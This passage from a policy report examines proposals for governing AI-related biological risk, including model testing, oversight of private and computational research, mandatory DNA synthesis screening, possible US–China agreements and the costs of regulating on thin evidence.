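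Testing is also the measure most limited by the science. The INHR recommendations advise testers not to confirm a danger in the laboratory if doing so could produce "genuinely dangerous biological constructs", and to develop safe substitutes. It is then uncertain how well each substitute represents the construct it replaces.

More money would help. NTI asked for at least $8 million a year for CAISI's work on AI and biology. That would pay for about four laboratory trials if each cost as much as the 2025 trial that followed 153 novices. NTI also wants 1 to 2 per cent of federal biotechnology investment to go to safety and security, which would be $150 million to $300 million of the commission's $15 billion over five years.

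### Rules for private and computer-only research

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes extending federal oversight of dual-use research to private companies and to *in silico* work, which is the most direct response to the two gaps in American research policy. Someone who designed a more transmissible virus on a computer would then have similar duties at a university and at a start-up.

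The Belfer Center report proposes a single law on high-risk biological research, with safety requirements that rise with the risk. These would apply to every laboratory, including "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. NTI's proposal would mostly keep the existing system. Its mandatory reviews would cover every federal agency that funds or conducts dual-use research, but not companies that fund their own.

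Congress would have to pass a law to cover private research, as the White House acknowledged in its July policy. It could probably do this fairly easily for laboratories, which have addresses, equipment and suppliers. The part of the proposal covering computer-only research is much weaker, because it would be hard to enforce and could burden vaccine research. The Johns Hopkins briefing proposes limiting that burden by focusing on pathogens with global consequences, but someone would still have to judge which designs might lead to such a pathogen.

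### The June 2026 letter on DNA screening

Screening DNA orders has attracted much wider support than any of these ideas. On 4 June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, published an open letter it had helped organise. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Executives from the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM also signed.

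The signatories also included people who are usually sceptical of strong claims about AI or who work on open models, such as Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, which is known for releasing open models. The biologist David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and Gerald Parker, a former White House biosecurity official, signed too.

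The letter asks legislators to require screening for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. Suppliers would have to check sequences, verify customers and keep records of orders. The signatories wanted Congress to act before the end of its session, and said states should also consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. The White House has since required screening for purchases by recipients of federal life-sciences money, but the screening bills had not passed by mid-November.

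The records matter because a buyer can split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and order them from different companies. No single supplier would see the whole sequence, but investigators could later use the records to connect the orders. The Belfer Center paper on dual-use biotechnology goes further and proposes a central system to detect split orders before anyone makes the DNA. That system might catch more buyers, but it would hold the research plans of thousands of companies and would be an obvious target for spies.

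The signatories call the evidence on AI's present dangers "genuinely mixed" and say that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of the technology. Researchers have known how to rebuild viruses from strands of DNA for more than 20 years, so DNA suppliers would have reason to check their customers even if language models stopped improving.

### Why AI companies support a duty on other firms

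The heads of AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry, since DNA suppliers bear most of the cost of screening. Screening may also benefit the AI companies. If lawmakers trust the check on DNA orders, they may feel less pressure to restrict models, and companies may be able to refuse fewer legitimate biology questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic can be right to support DNA screening even though it serves their interests. Screening also deals with people who use another company's open-weight model, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot control with their own filters. Anthropic has also proposed duties that would apply to itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, it published a policy framework in June 2026 under which developers of the most advanced models would test for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. It would be a bad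 sign if AI companies later cited DNA screening as a reason to oppose such duties.

The suppliers who signed have their own commercial reasons for doing so. Critics worry that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves and drive out small competitors, which is known as regulatory capture. In *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers this concern largely unpersuasive because the market is competitive and fragmented, cheap screening tools exist, and regulators could adapt their standards to different kinds of business.

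This reply is convincing for software that compares sequences. It is less convincing for customer checks, which need staff. A fragmented, competitive market can also become concentrated after regulation. Congress could reduce this danger by letting suppliers appeal against requirements that do not suit them.

### International standards

A researcher or buyer can get around one country's rules by finding another country with weaker ones. INHR therefore recommends that governments share information about threats and explore international agreements. It also supports an expert body for the Convention, and the Convention's working group is already negotiating one.

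The supporters are an unusual mix for 2025, including a biosecurity centre at Tianjin University, St Petersburg State University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an Indian military think tank. CNAS experts helped draft the text, but CNAS did not endorse it because it does not take institutional positions. The working group's members took part as individuals, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments would accept.

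Agreement was also partly due to cautious wording. Governments should "consider" whether mandates would be useful and when to limit open release of dangerous models. The point of contact is more concrete and would cost little to create. If a health ministry in one country found a suspicious AI-designed virus, it would know whom to call in another. But to do anything more, each government would need to pass its own laws, which the recommendations do not oblige it to do.

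### A US–China agreement on DNA screening

ChinaTalk proposes a much narrower agreement between the United States and China, limited to screening DNA orders. It contrasts this with most arms control, in which both sides must act at the same time and check that the other has not cheated. Under a screening agreement, each country would do something it already wants to do and show the other that it has done it. Screening suits this approach because a country that screens orders protects itself even if its rival does nothing.

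China would have something to build on, because the suppliers BGI and GenScript already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. ChinaTalk suggests that customer checks might be easier in China, where the state already verifies most people's identities. It also claims that leading Chinese AI models do about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have much weaker safeguards. If that is right, China has at least as much reason as the United States to safeguard DNA synthesis.

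The two governments could first require their own suppliers to screen every order. They could then exchange general results from tests in which officials place harmless orders that should trigger an alert. Neither government would have to open a military laboratory to the other or share a list of the sequences that worried it most.

For now, however, the United States would be asking China for something it does not require at home, because the November policy does not cover private buyers. China has no national requirement to screen DNA orders either, although parts of its Biosecurity Law could plausibly support one. An American law covering the whole market would therefore help in the negotiations as well as in the United States.

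Even a successful agreement would not cover suppliers in other countries, and Chinese officials could enforce it more strictly against small firms than against favoured companies. Testing would reveal some of these problems only if each government trusted the other's results.

It is unclear whether the two governments are officially discussing any of this. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, and the American announcement included a channel for AI incidents. The governments could use such a channel to warn each other after a model had helped someone design a pathogen, but it would not establish what DNA suppliers must check beforehand. The Belfer Center report recommends a structured dialogue with China on the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to earlier talks on nuclear terrorism.

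### James Lewis's case against a treaty

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that three political conditions are missing.

Coordinated action requires governments to see the danger in a similar way, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must also agree that the danger calls for joint action, but China seems to believe that it can manage the risks of AI without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. The talks must also involve few enough countries to succeed. Lewis regards the United Nations as too large a forum to start in, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India would resent being left out of talks between the United States and China.

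He adds that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. In past talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Equipment that also has peaceful uses makes inspection even harder. Officials once considered restricting breweries because the same tanks could grow bacteria for a weapon.

The Convention's record supports much of this. Its members have spent years arguing over a small scientific body, so a new treaty restricting AI models and allowing inspections looks very unlikely any time soon. Lewis's case is weaker on the danger itself. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that attackers have used them only in a salad bar and a subway car. He leaves out Japan's plague attacks in China and the anthrax letters of 2001. The novices who failed at basic laboratory tasks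 in the 2025 trial also give some reason to doubt that making a weapon is easy.

The better reply to Lewis is that many of the proposals do not need a treaty. A government can test models, license laboratories and screen DNA on its own, and it gains some protection even if no other country does the same. His conditions apply fully to an agreement that limits what rival states may do, but much less to one in which each state reports on safety measures it wanted anyway.

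### Lost research

Many scientists fear that new rules will stop useful work, as the American Society for Microbiology warned about the July policy. The NSCEB commissioners, who support stronger security, share part of this concern. They point out that a sudden moratorium makes researchers lose time, money and public trust, and that duplicated inspections frustrate laboratory staff without making anyone safer.

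They also concede that the government does not routinely measure how much its policies reduce innovation or improve security. Supporters of stricter rules therefore cannot show that the existing rules prevent attacks, and opponents cannot show how many discoveries those rules prevent.

On DNA screening, ChinaTalk replies that an order takes days to fill while a drug takes years to develop, so a short delay hardly matters. Suppliers with about 80 per cent of the world's capacity already screen voluntarily, which suggests that screening has not crippled them. ChinaTalk also cites a Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimate that every £1 Britain spent on screening would avert £3.50 in losses. Any such estimate depends heavily on the likelihood of an attack, which nobody knows with much confidence.

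The comparison with drug development fits a pharmaceutical company better than a doctoral student who orders a new gene every week and cannot continue until it arrives. Regulators could help by setting deadlines for suppliers to resolve flagged orders. They could also merge inspections, as the commission recommends, so that laboratories have less existing paperwork when they take on new duties.

Rules on computational research would be harder to defend this way. A scientist may run thousands of predictions in a day, so even a quick approval for each one could make some projects impossible.

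### Publicising hazards

An attacker can learn where to look from a public warning, a test standard that describes exactly which skills make a model dangerous, or a government report that lists the sequences its screening tools miss. This objection applies more to careless regulation than to regulation as such, but because companies have to see a rule to follow it, the problem affects most of the proposals.

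According to LBC, McCallum recalled al-Qaida at the time of the September 2001 attacks and told his audience that many terrorists had long wanted biological weapons. A general statement that AI could help them therefore reveals little. Disclosing a particular gap in a screening tool, however, could save a capable attacker months of work.

Governments can publish a legal duty while restricting access to the details. A law might require that AI models not help people build pathogens that could cause a pandemic, while government testers keep their test questions confidential. Suppliers could receive software updates without a public explanation of what the earlier version had missed.

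Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside scientists cannot correct a bad test that they are not allowed to see, and an official who overestimates the danger can use confidentiality to avoid criticism. A small group of independent experts with security clearances could check the tests. The commission suggests that agencies keep a list of such people outside government, though for national security work more broadly.

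### Rules written on thin evidence

Even supporters of new rules disagree about how serious the problem is now. The Johns Hopkins briefing describes present risks as low. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), written with the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, gives a more alarming assessment. It says language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. But such guidance may not lead to success in the laboratory, where the largest trial found no clear benefit for novices.

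Forecasts do not settle the question either. In 2023, according to the security magazine War on the Rocks, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted that within two to three years AI might be able to guide a user through each stage of designing a deadly pathogen. That period has ended or nearly so, and the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. The National Academies concluded in March 2025 that AI systems did not understand biology well enough to design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. Six months later, scientists reported working AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, though they had started from a well-understood natural virus.

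The if-then approach is a sensible response to this uncertainty. For example, officials might decide that if a controlled trial shows that a model helps novices recover a virus, developers must restrict that help to verified users. The rule would not burden researchers until there was a specific reason for it.

But the approach works only if the warning comes before the harm and the government can act on it quickly. A company might discover the dangerous ability in private, or the first clear sign might be an attack. Officials spent 13 years on the DNA guidance, so a plan to legislate once the evidence arrives is of little use unless Congress authorizes an agency to act in advance and states what would trigger that power.

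Congress could also leave the matter to the executive branch and supervise how it carries out the July and November policies, an option the Congressional Research Service lists alongside new laws. This would avoid a premature statute, but it would leave private buyers and researchers outside most of the rules, and a later president could revoke the policies as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

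Thin evidence weakens some proposals more than others. DNA screening was worth doing before language models existed, and shared tests would produce some of the missing evidence. A bill before the Senate, S. 4363, would have the next national biodefense assessment cover the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the government's powers, which costs little and commits nobody to a particular rule. The case for compulsory approval of computational research depends much more on AI designs being both dangerous and likely to work, so legislators have good reason to wait for better evidence before requiring it.
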